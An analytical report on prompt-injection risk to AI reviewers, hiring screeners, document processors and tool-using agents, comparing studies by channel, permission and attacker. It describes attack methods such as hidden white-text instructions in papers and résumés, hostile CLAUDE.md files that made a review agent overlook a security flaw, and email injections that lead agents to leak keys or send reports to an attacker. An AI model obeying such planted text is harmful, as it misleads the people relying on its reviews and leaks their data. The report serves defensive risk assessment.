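In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for research papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts. Some instructions were just requests for a positive review, while others set out a detailed evaluation framework. Eighteen is probably an undercount, because the search looked for obvious phrases and authors can delete an instruction before the final version appears.

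A hidden instruction doesn't necessarily work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real examples on a language model. The model included weaknesses in its review despite the instruction to leave them out. It also praised the paper, but it did the same in a second run without the instruction, so the praise wasn't evidence that the attack had worked.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with 12 models and 898 papers submitted to two major AI conferences. Each model reviewed the papers with and without an instruction that software could read but humans could not see. The instruction often raised poor ratings to a level good enough for acceptance, but its effect differed sharply between model families. The models also disagreed when there was no hidden instruction. Llama 3.3 70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did on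 a ten-point scale, whereas GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower in two of the three sets of papers. An average over models would therefore be a poor forecast for any one model, even when the papers are honest.

Authors can also influence a model without hiding anything. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, had an AI agent revise the presentation of recent papers without changing their data, figures, equations or proofs. The agent could rewrite the abstract, related work and discussion, and it used the AI reviewer's comments to choose its next changes. The reviewer's score rose by at least one point out of ten in 75.1% of cases, and the average gain was 1.21 points. Emphasising a paper's strengths reliably worked, but trying to argue away its weaknesses often backfired.

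An honest author might make many of the same edits, and a filter for hidden instructions would not catch them. The problem is how the model weighs what it reads. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, describe an experiment in which researchers altered 133 accepted papers. Some edits broke the scientific support for a claim, while others changed only the presentation. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. Such a reviewer may agree well with human reviewers as long as good writing and good science tend to occur together. Once authors optimise the writing alone, that link changes, and the earlier agreement is no longer a reliable guide to how well the AI reviews papers.

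Wang and colleagues surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found little evidence so far that such manipulation has changed official decisions. Conferences have limited what AI reviews can decide. At AAAI-26, an AI conference, all 22,977 papers that entered full review received an AI review, but these reviews contained no scores or acceptance recommendations.

### Job applications

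The job site Indeed has found hidden instructions in real résumés, usually in tiny white text. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025) tested how such text affects a system that rates applicants from 0 to 4 on each of an employer's criteria, where 0 means the résumé contains no evidence that the applicant meets the criterion. They ran 1,200 experiments, one for each combination of ten injected texts, five OpenAI models, twelve ways of arranging the prompt and two output formats. All used the same 50 pairs of applicants and jobs.

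An attack counted as successful if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount. 0.8% of attacks succeeded against o4-mini and 52.1% against GPT-4.1-mini. How the prompt was arranged mattered just as much. None of the ten texts worked on GPT-4.1-mini with the best arrangement, and all ten worked with the worst. The best arrangements marked the applicant's text as untrusted and warned the model about an attack.

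These models are no longer current, but two employers could have used the same one on the same résumés and correctly reported success rates of 0% and 100%. Even where the rate was 0%, the instruction may have helped one or two applicants, because with 50 applications per experiment, so small an effect would probably not have produced a significant difference.

### Supplier and safety paperwork

An experiment by Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), reported in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, comes closest to testing whether results transfer between document tasks. Five models had to turn source documents into six kinds of industrial paperwork: product descriptions, hazard summaries, maintenance orders, compliance records for suppliers' bids, quality-control reports and customs classifications. The source documents were synthetic because real ones are often confidential.

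The injected instructions were meant to make the model override its task, leave out information, insert something false, break the required format or reveal confidential details. Attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

| Results split by | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Customs classification, 59.0% | Product descriptions and quality control, both 70.4% |
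| Type of content | Overriding the task, 47.7% | Inserting false information, 74 to 97% depending on the task |
| Place of the instruction | Inside the document, 57.0% | At the end of the prompt, 73.2% |
| Model | Claude Sonnet, 10.7% | Qwen2.5-7B, 89.7% |

The type of content mattered more than the task, which favours pooling within this class of work. The six task averages have a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points after subtracting sampling noise. If the trials were independent, the 95% prediction interval for a seventh task with the same models and mix of attacks would be roughly 53 to 77%. That interval is wide, but it would still rule out a seventh kind of paperwork being safe.

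A company using only one model can't apply that interval directly. The standard deviation between models was about 33 points, and three small open models accounted for about four fifths of all successes. Watson and colleagues report results by task and by model, but not for each model on each task, so the task averages could be similar even if one model handled customs forms well and inspection notes badly.

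The averages also obscure how much the success of instructions to leave out information varied, from 27% of trials on maintenance orders to 78% on quality-control reports. Lawyers would most want a stable rate for this type of attack, because someone trying to keep a damaging document out of a lawsuit has a similar goal. These attacks would have to be kept separate in the pool, and even then the prediction would be very uncertain.

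For most offices, 57.0% is also a better starting point than 65.1%, because a supplier can usually write only in the document. To place an instruction at the end of the prompt, the supplier would need access to the company's own software or to whatever passes text into it.

#### What counts as a success

Watson and colleagues detected successful attacks by searching the output for text that the attack should have produced. This is quick and consistent, but it can't always distinguish a model that obeyed an attack from one that warned about it. In one run, Claude Sonnet kept the correct price on a supplier's quote and added a note that the document contained an instruction to change it. The note repeated the false price, so a simple text search might count the run as a success for the attack. False-information attacks on Claude were counted as successful 45% of the time, compared with 0 to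 5% for the other types, and the 45% may be somewhat too high for this reason. In another run, though, the warning itself did harm, because the model reported a suspicious confidential reference and printed it in the report.

The studies also define success differently. Yang and colleagues count a gain of at least one point for one paper, Akdemir and Levy count a significant shift across a whole set of applications, and Watson and colleagues count a piece of text in one output. Averaging 75%, 52% and 65% would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

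#### Wrong outputs and unauthorised actions

In all these settings, the model reads and writes but can't act. A successful attack gives an applicant too high a rating, removes a hazard from a summary or marks a relevant document for discard. The damage comes later, when a person or another program relies on the output. Until then, someone can compare the output with the original or check the facts against a separate source, as Watson and colleagues recommend. An agent with tools can do damage before anyone checks its output, by sending a file or making a payment itself.

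A wrong output can cause serious harm. If it omits a hazard, for example, a worker may be injured. But organisations can often reduce this harm with the checks they already use for honest mistakes, such as a second reader or a blind sample, if those checks cover enough of the documents that someone has a reason to falsify.

### When the attacker's goal resembles the task

Many prompt injection tests give the attacker a goal unrelated to the user's request. For example, the user asks an agent to schedule a payment, and the injected text tells it to change the user's password. An author trying to influence a document review usually wants a less conspicuous change, such as a higher score in an otherwise identical review or one altered fact in a summary.

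In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, NTBench, to compare the two kinds of goal. For each task, they started from an acceptable answer and had a language model write variants that kept most of it but introduced an error. The model also wrote an instruction asking for each variant. If the user wants to set up a recurring payment, the close variant might change the payment date by one day. The language tasks include answering questions from a document and summarising it. The agent tasks shown below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for banking, travel and office work.

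| Success on a single attempt | Agent, unrelated goal | Agent, error close to the task | Language tasks, unrelated goal | Language tasks, error close to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 27.1% |

With three attempts, the attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentDojo rose to 2.3% for unrelated goals and 32.4% for close ones. On one set of summarisation tasks, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time with an unrelated goal and 23.8% with a close one. The attacks were the same for every model, and nobody adjusted them when they failed.

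The models' ranking also changed. On the language tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted unrelated goals better than Claude Opus 5, but it was about twice as likely to accept an error close to the task. A law firm that chose between them using the usual kind of test, which measures resistance to unrelated goals, would have picked the model more easily misled by errors close to the task.

Part of the gap on AgentDojo may come from the scoring. An attack with an unrelated goal counted as successful if the attacker's aim was achieved in the simulated environment, while a close error that involved a tool counted if the agent called the right tool with the key details the attacker wanted. The comparison on language tasks is cleaner, because a language model judged both kinds of attack and agreed with human experts on 91 to 93% of a sample. The experts also confirmed that 91% of a sample of the supposed errors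 were errors. Neither the model's disagreements with the experts nor the supposed errors they rejected are common enough to explain a difference between 0.1% and 15.9%.

The industrial study supports this. False information was the most successful type of attack on every task, and openly overriding the instructions was generally among the least successful. Watson and colleagues suggest that false information works because a request to correct a fact looks like ordinary work. The organisers of ICML 2026, another large AI conference, used a similar effect when they hid markers in manuscripts to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Wang and colleagues describe separate tests of this technique in which the hidden text asked for a particular citation, which appeared in 98.6% of AI reviews on average. Adding a citation doesn't conflict with writing a review, so a model is unlikely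 to refuse.

These results limit how well agent tests can predict the results of document tests, and vice versa. A model that rarely gives up passwords or makes unwanted payments as an agent might still raise an applicant's score, and one that often accepts a changed date in a summary might still refuse to send confidential files to a stranger. Both the type of output and the attacker's goal contribute to this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar rates for close errors as an agent and on language tasks, 13.7% and 15.9%, so the attacker's goal mattered more for that model than the presence of tools. This doesn't hold equally for every model, since Claude Opus 5 had rates of 3.4% and 7.6%. If a pool recorded the attacker's goal with each result, a newcomer could select the attacks that match what her own authors want.

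The model that wrote the attack instructions in NTBench had the advantage of seeing the user's request and an acceptable answer. Authors in a real review often know nearly as much. An applicant can read the job advertisement, and a researcher can usually find the conference's review form online.

Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal such attacks. Suppose that one in 100 documents reaching the thirteenth office contains an instruction aimed at a plausible wrong category, and that 15.9% of these instructions work. The attacks would raise the error rate from 2% to about 2.16%, still well below the 3% limit, and a random sample of 200 documents would contain an average of 0.3 such errors. The office could sample its mail every month and see no change, even if a sender who put such an instruction in every document got the wrong category about one time in six.

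## How input channels and permissions change prompt-injection risk

The thirteenth office lets its model send documents by email, so a planted instruction there could send a client's papers to a stranger, not just misfile a letter. Five things have to happen first: hostile text enters through some channel, the model reads it, the model treats it as an instruction, the model has permission to do what it asks, and the action takes effect. Published attack success rates are often measured with several of these steps held fixed, so a deployer has to know which ones before using the rate elsewhere.

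### The steps as a product

The probability that an incoming message causes harm is:

P(hostile) × P(read) × P(followed) × P(permitted) × P(takes effect)

Each probability applies only to cases that got through all the earlier steps, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Adding email changes most of these probabilities.

| Step | Twelve offices | Thirteenth office |
|---|---|---|
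| Hostile text enters | Only if staff pick a hostile document from a closed case | Whenever anyone with the address sends one |
| The model reads it | Yes, after a clerk uploads the document | Yes, before any person has seen it |
| The model treats it as an instruction | Unmeasured | Unmeasured, and possibly different for email |
| The model has permission | It can only choose a category | It can send documents |
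| The action takes effect | A clerk can notice a wrong category | The email leaves at once |

For leaked papers, the fourth factor is zero in the twelve offices, so the product is zero no matter how easily the model follows hostile instructions. Their clean record on leaks is therefore no evidence about the third factor, which the new office depends on.

Suppose the thirteenth office receives 50,000 messages a year, and one in 1,000 contains an instruction to send out client papers. The model reads every message, follows 2% of these instructions and always has permission to send, and the mail server blocks one such email in ten. The chance of a leak is then 0.001 × 1 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.000018 per message, or about one leak a year. A pool could supply the 2% if its attacks arrived in the same way. The office can work out the model's permission to send and the server's block rate from its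 own settings, but the senders determine how many messages are hostile. If they sent 1,000 a year instead of 50, and the model still followed 2%, there would be about 18 leaks a year.

Testers often set the second factor to one. For its browser tests, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the attack. In real use, the model may never see it, because many assistants search a store of documents and show the model only the best matches. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, repeated its instructions under many topic headings in one long email, which made searches on many different topics more likely to retrieve the email.

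An attack success rate can also be low because the agent stopped early. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark of long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 3.2%. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short. An office with a larger budget might get a much higher rate from the same model.

### The same text through different channels

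A channel is a route by which text reaches the model. *SoK* (2026) reports that the 2026 classification by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes direct input, retrieved content, tool output, the connection to a tool and persistent memory. One surface can contain several channels. An email agent, for example, reads message bodies, attachments, its own earlier notes and the descriptions of its tools.

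#### Configuration files and pull requests

The clearest evidence that input channels affect prompt-injection risk comes from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. An outsider proposes a change to a project by submitting a pull request, which contains the altered files and a text explaining them. Many projects have an AI agent review pull requests automatically. A search in September 2026 found about 30,000 workflow files that referred to just one such agent, Anthropic's.

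Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, attacked such agents in real but temporary projects of their own. One attack told the agent to publish an access key. Another tried to make it overlook a security flaw in the submitted code. They delivered each attack in two ways:

- In the pull-request text, which the agent receives as material to review.
- In a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, which normally holds the project owner's standing instructions to the agent.

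An outsider can include a configuration file among the altered files, and the harness loads it before the review begins, as if the owner had written it. In the attack on the agent's judgement, the file contained an instruction not to flag comparison operators in security code, on the grounds that another team handled them. Claude followed the instruction and missed a flaw in a comparison operator, although it had found the same flaw without the file.

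To check that the result didn't depend on exact wording, Isbarov and colleagues had another model write ten paraphrases of each attack for each channel. For both attacks, all ten paraphrases succeeded through the configuration file and all ten failed through the pull-request text. The test covered one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one workflow, with one run per paraphrase.

Their wider comparison of nine models used fewer attacks but found a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every tested attack in pull-request and issue text but were vulnerable to both attacks in configuration files. GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable through both channels. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both, so an attack can fail even when the harness trusts the wrong file.

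The platform also affected whether attacks in pull-request text worked. With Anthropic's agent, both configuration-file attacks succeeded in all five runs on GitHub, GitLab and Hugging Face, three sites for sharing code or AI models. When the attacks were placed in the pull-request text instead, both failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the attack on the access key succeeded in all five runs and the attack on the agent's judgement in one. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives pull-request text the same authority as the owner's instructions, but they did not inspect the agent to confirm this.

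Five runs are enough to distinguish 0 successes from 5, but too few to estimate a small rate well, because zero successes in five are compatible with a true rate of up to 43%.

A law office could create the same weakness by accident. Suppose the thirteenth office keeps a folder of house rules for the model, including one to file engagement letters under "correspondence". If the system also saves incoming attachments in that folder, the model can load a stranger's document as a house rule. A test that put hostile text only in the body of an email would miss this.

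#### Tool output and tool descriptions

The gap between GitInject's two channels is perhaps unsurprising, because its configuration files carry the owner's authority. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared two channels with a less obvious difference in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They gave 13 models banking, travel, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo, and placed the same hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does and when to use it.

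Averaged over all models, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool output and 31.5% through descriptions, so the two channels looked about equally dangerous. But for individual models, the difference could be very large.

| Attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of task | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
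| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |

A buyer who ranked these models by their resistance to hostile tool output would have learned almost nothing about their resistance to hostile tool descriptions. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two channels, compared with about 39 if the channels had been unrelated. The correlation between the models' average rates in the two channels is about −0.1, or 0.3 without Gemini-3-Flash.

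Testing only through tool output would have understated the risk slightly for most models and greatly for a few, so the error was less widespread than it appears from the rankings. For the median model, the rate through the worse channel was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the rate through tool output. The average difference was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Buyers couldn't have identified these two as exceptions from the tool-output results, where they had the lowest rates.

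How much each result matters to an office also depends on the steps an attack requires. Anyone can put text in a tool's output by sending an email that the tool will fetch, but an attacker usually has to supply or tamper with the tool itself to write its description. An office that writes its own tools could reasonably worry less about GPT-5.4's 29.4% result than one that installs tools from strangers.

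#### Memory and tool output

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, March 2026), a small study, found an even larger gap. Wang put a unique string in each hostile text to trace how far it travelled over 950 runs with five models. DeepSeek Chat sent the attacker a report in none of the 24 runs where the text was already in the agent's stored notes, but in all eight runs where the text arrived in a tool's output.

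A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals are roughly 0 to 14% for memory and 68 to 100% for tool output. However, Wang set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so repeated runs are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is greater than these intervals show. Wang suggests that DeepSeek gives more weight to live tool results than to stored notes, but the experiment can't confirm this.

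The tracing also showed where other models stopped the attack. In one scenario, an agent read a hostile web page and wrote a summary to memory, and a second agent read the summary and acted on it. Every model's first agent received the attack. With two Claude models, the hostile string never appeared in the summary in 40 runs, so it never reached the second agent. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, it reached the second agent every time.

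A result for the second agent alone would not show whether the agent resists hostile notes or never received any. If an office replaced the model that writes the summaries, it could no longer learn anything about the second agent from the earlier result.

### Predicting the weak channel

In a test close to the question of pooling, Sakib and colleagues also used three of the four kinds of task to find each model's weaker channel, then checked whether the same channel was weaker on the fourth. The prediction was right in 40 of 52 cases (77%). Always naming tool output as the weaker channel would have been right in 31 to 34 cases, depending on how one counts three ties, so a model's results on the other three kinds of task did improve the prediction.

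That 77% is based on only 13 models, and its 95% interval runs from 60 to 92%. Knowing which channel is weaker also isn't enough to predict how often attacks will succeed. Averaged over the models, attacks through tool output succeeded 58% of the time in the Slack tasks and 10% in the office tasks. Sakib and colleagues could predict the weaker channel for a model that had already been through the tests, but they had no comparable success with an unfamiliar family of models.

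The managing partner could use other offices' results on the same model to decide which channel to test first, but those results would be a poor basis for skipping the other channel.

#### Defences built for another channel

A defence can work as designed and still fail because it covers the wrong channel. Wang tested three defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, separately and together. In eight runs per combination, every attack through tool output, or through a web page that one agent summarised for another, still succeeded.

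Each defence left an input unprotected, and an ordinary attack could use it. The first marked document text as untrusted, but the hostile text came in a tool's response. The second inspected the agent's outgoing queries, but the attack was in the replies. The third scanned what the agent wrote to memory, so it couldn't catch a hostile note that was there before the session began.

Sakib and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem with three models on banking tasks. Repeating the user's request after each tool result reduced the success rate of attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. A deployer who read only the first result could wrongly assume that the defence also helped against attacks through tool descriptions, the more dangerous channel.

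### Permissions and effects

Changing what an agent can do may reduce the risk even if the model remains just as easy to fool. Isbarov and colleagues tested several changes to the GitHub workflows against nine attacks that arrived by pull request, and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews completed |
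|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Stop leaving the project's access key on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including shell commands | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove text files ending in .md before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Removing the access key didn't affect the reviews because they didn't need it. Restricting tools stopped every key-stealing attack, but one ordinary review needed those tools. The third change closes an input channel because the hostile configuration files were .md files. It would not help if a later version of the software read its instructions from another type of file, and Isbarov and colleagues note that the number of these file types is growing.

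Four of the nine attacks were meant only to influence the review. An agent needs no special permission to leave out a criticism, so neither removing the key nor restricting tools stopped any of them. A fifth attack made the agent do expensive work that the owner paid for, which requires only that the agent run.

P(permitted) therefore has to refer to a specific harm. The thirteenth office could let its model send documents only to addresses already in the case file. That would reduce P(permitted) to almost zero for sending documents to a stranger, but not for sending them to the opposing side's lawyer, whose address is in the file. It would also do nothing about a message worded to be filed in the wrong category.

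#### When a simulated action differs from a real one

Many benchmarks replace real tools with simulated ones. To see what this leaves out, Isbarov and colleagues ran comparable attacks in three simulators and compared the results with 69 outcomes from real workflows, where 14 attacks had succeeded and 55 had failed. AgentDojo correctly predicted four of the 14 successes, but it also predicted success for eight of the 55 failures. The other two simulators predicted none of the 14 successes.

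Those two were still right in 80% of cases, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did. Overall accuracy is as misleading here as low elusion is in document review.

The errors came from the last step of the attacks. In one attack, the model ran a command to read an access key. The simulated computer returned nothing, so the attack counted as a failure, but the real one returned a working key. The opposite error occurred when the simulator let out data that the real network would have blocked. None of the three benchmarks was designed to represent GitHub's systems, and a simulator that represented them could narrow the gap between simulated and real results.

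Sometimes the platform stops an attack before it starts. One attack worked in all five runs when the researchers submitted it from the project owner's account. From an outsider's account it never started, because GitHub left out information that the workflow needed to run. The model's behaviour didn't affect that outcome. At a law office, the equivalent might be whether the mail server rejects some attachments.

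#### Attacks that leave the user's task intact

An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the user's task. In one of Wang's scenarios, a compromised agent sent the requested report to the right supervisor and then sent another to the attacker. In tests of GPT-5 by Nguyen and colleagues, 26.3% of attacks succeeded, and the model completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary part of the task.

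The thirteenth office therefore can't take satisfied clients as evidence that nothing leaked, because clients would get their receipts and documents either way. The office would have to check the log of outgoing messages for any that nobody had a reason to send.

### Claude models compared by surface

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lets readers compare models on three surfaces. The rates below are the shares of prompt-injection attempts that succeeded without safeguards and with thinking on. Brackets show the number of scenarios broken at least once.

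| | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Attacker | Software trained on these scenarios against older models | Software optimised directly on these scenarios | Attacks written by professional testers |
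| Attempts per scenario | 200 | 200 | 10 |

Rates can't be compared directly across columns, because the attackers and the number of attempts differ. For example, Sonnet 5's rates of 0.93% in the browser and 2.25% on computer use aren't evidence that it is safer in a browser. Comparing the four models within a column is more informative, because they all faced the same kind of test.

The model with the lower attack success rate differs by input channel. On computer use, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 about a third as often as against Sonnet 5, but in the browser they succeeded about 32 times as often. The computer-use difference is weak evidence, because the attacker broke four of 14 scenarios with each model. The two models were also nearly level in coding. The browser result is the one that would matter to a buyer, because the attacker broke 71 scenarios with Mythos 5 and nine with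 Sonnet 5.

This was hard to predict from Mythos 5's other results. When Anthropic launched the model in June, it had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

The effect of thinking also depended on the surface. Turning thinking on lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. An office that turned thinking on for its browser agent because of the coding results would have made that agent easier to attack.

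The gap between surfaces was even wider in VentureBeat's figures for the older Opus 4.6, with an attack success rate of 0% in coding and 78.6% on computer use after 200 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic card, gives a success rate of 18 to 20% for a single attempt on computer use. If attempts had been independent, seven or eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. But attacks had still failed in about a fifth of the scenarios after 200 attempts, so the risk depended heavily on the task even within one surface.

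### The part of robustness that carries over

There is also good evidence on the other side, because Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by a similar amount on all three surfaces. The odds of a successful attack, p/(1 − p), fell by a factor of 13 in coding, 14 in computer use and 12 in the browser. Opus 5 also did better on Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, where the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

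The earlier move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview followed the same pattern. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, the single-attempt attack success rate on computer use fell from 17.8% to 0.43%, and the browser rate fell from 80% to under 1%. These improvements suggest that models have some general resistance to instructions in outside content, whatever surface it comes from. Without it, a new model would get better on one surface and worse on another about as often as it improved on both.

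The July figures allow a rough test of how well this shared component predicts a missing result. Suppose a buyer knew all of Opus 4.8's rates but only the coding and computer-use rates of the other three models. For each model, the buyer could measure how far its log-odds fell below Opus 4.8's on those two surfaces, average the two differences, and apply the average to Opus 4.8's browser rate of 31.5% to estimate that model's browser rate. This method compares models only within a surface, so the different attackers matter less.

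| | Predicted browser rate | Measured browser rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 3.6% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 4.9% | 0.93% |

The prediction for Opus 5 is excellent, though partly by luck, since all its computer-use failures came from one scenario. The prediction is too low by a factor of eight for Mythos 5 and too high by a factor of five for Sonnet 5. The three predictions are similar, so they would not have shown a buyer the most important difference between the models. The method correctly predicts that all three would do better than Opus 4.8, though Mythos 5 was only slightly better.

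A random-effects model would split this variation in prompt-injection risk into a model effect, a surface effect and an interaction between the two. Better general training can lower an AI model's risk on every surface, but the interaction can still leave that risk high on one of them. The interaction is part of the between-context variance, and three AI models from one company are far too few to estimate it.

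#### Newer models and other harnesses

Newer or larger models from developers other than Anthropic have not been consistently safer. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on 40 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as fixing software or organising files, with 56 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. They succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. In GitInject, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted the configuration-file attacks that had worked on their predecessors, but the newest from Google did not.

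Nguyen and colleagues also replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, without changing the model, task or attack. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. This is encouraging for users of those products, but the drop probably overstates the protection they offer.

One reason is that the sample contained only attacks that had already worked. Some had probably succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second try even in the original harness. Nobody replayed the attacks that had failed the first time, some of which might have worked in the new harnesses. Another reason is that some agents did poorly at their ordinary work, which gave them fewer chances to carry out an attack. GPT-4o-mini, for example, completed only 14 to 21% of the users' tasks in the commercial harnesses.

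Across the models in this experiment, the share of attacks that still worked ranged from 9% to 36% and didn't rise steadily with a model's original attack success rate. Multiplying every old rate in a pool by 0.22 would therefore not correct for a new harness.

#### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1 also show that risk varies by surface. The model was Anthropic's most robust so far against Gray Swan's fixed attacks, which had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Anthropic reports a rate of 4.1% for computer use, about four times the overall rate, but 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

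Coding was one of the safer surfaces in that test, but with a trained attacker, the fallback to an older model brought its attack success rate to 9.26%. In the browser, about 3% of attempts succeeded. The testers reused browser attacks they had developed against Opus 4.7, so the 3% doesn't show how often attacks written for Fable 5.1 would succeed.

Which of these figures best fits the office's case depends on how its agent reads email. If the office's software fetches each message and passes the text to the model, the tool-use result is the closest match. If the agent opens the mailbox in a web browser and clicks through it, the browser result is closer, even though a stranger's email would be the same either way.

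Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and published a card for it in November 2026. The model again differs from its Mythos counterpart only in its safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An office that upgrades has reason to hope for lower rates, since Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in all of Anthropic's prompt injection tests. It would still need a test result for Fable 5.2 with the safeguards the office will use, on the surface where its email arrives.

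## Attackers who adapt

The result of testing Fable 5.2 on the right surface would still depend on who attacked it. An attack success rate describes a system and an attacker together, so one model can have several. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, has at least three, all based on work by Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which about 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. They then ran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in the competition against Opus 4.5, and 2.5% succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt on a separate benchmark of "very strong" attacks.

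Let p(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against a given system. Testers can report two quite different things about it:

- the average of p(a) over a fixed list of attacks
- p(a) for the best attack that someone can find with a given amount of effort

An adaptive attacker, who revises attacks based on how the target responds, cares only about the success rate of the best attack. Suppose a list contains 1,000 attacks, of which one always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds the attack that works will succeed every time. If more offices run the same list and pool their results, they will measure the average more precisely but learn nothing new about the best attack.

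### Repeated attempts

If attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In July's coding test of Opus 5, p was 0.56% and the attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario. The formula gives 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or 67%, which is 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. On computer use, where p was 0.54%, the formula gives about nine broken scenarios out of 14, and the attacker broke one.

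Older tests show the same gap. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers tried 25 times to make the model carry out each of five harmful or unwanted tasks, such as running a malicious script or emailing out a login code.

| | Success rate of one attempt | Attempts | Broken if attempts were independent | Actually broken |
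|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 58% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

The formula overestimates every time because some scenarios are much weaker than others. The share of scenarios an attacker should expect to break in k attempts each is the average of 1 − (1 − pₛ)ᵏ over the scenarios, where pₛ is the success rate per attempt in scenario s. Once a scenario is weak enough to break within 200 attempts, further successes there don't increase the share. Using the average p for every scenario therefore gives an upper limit on the expected share, and the true share is further below that limit when failures are more clustered.

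On computer use, about 15 attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. At that rate, an office whose agent did similar work would have a 54% chance of a breach within ten attempts. The attacker never succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. The overall average of 0.54% describes neither group well, and a newcomer who sees only that average can't tell which group her own task belongs to.

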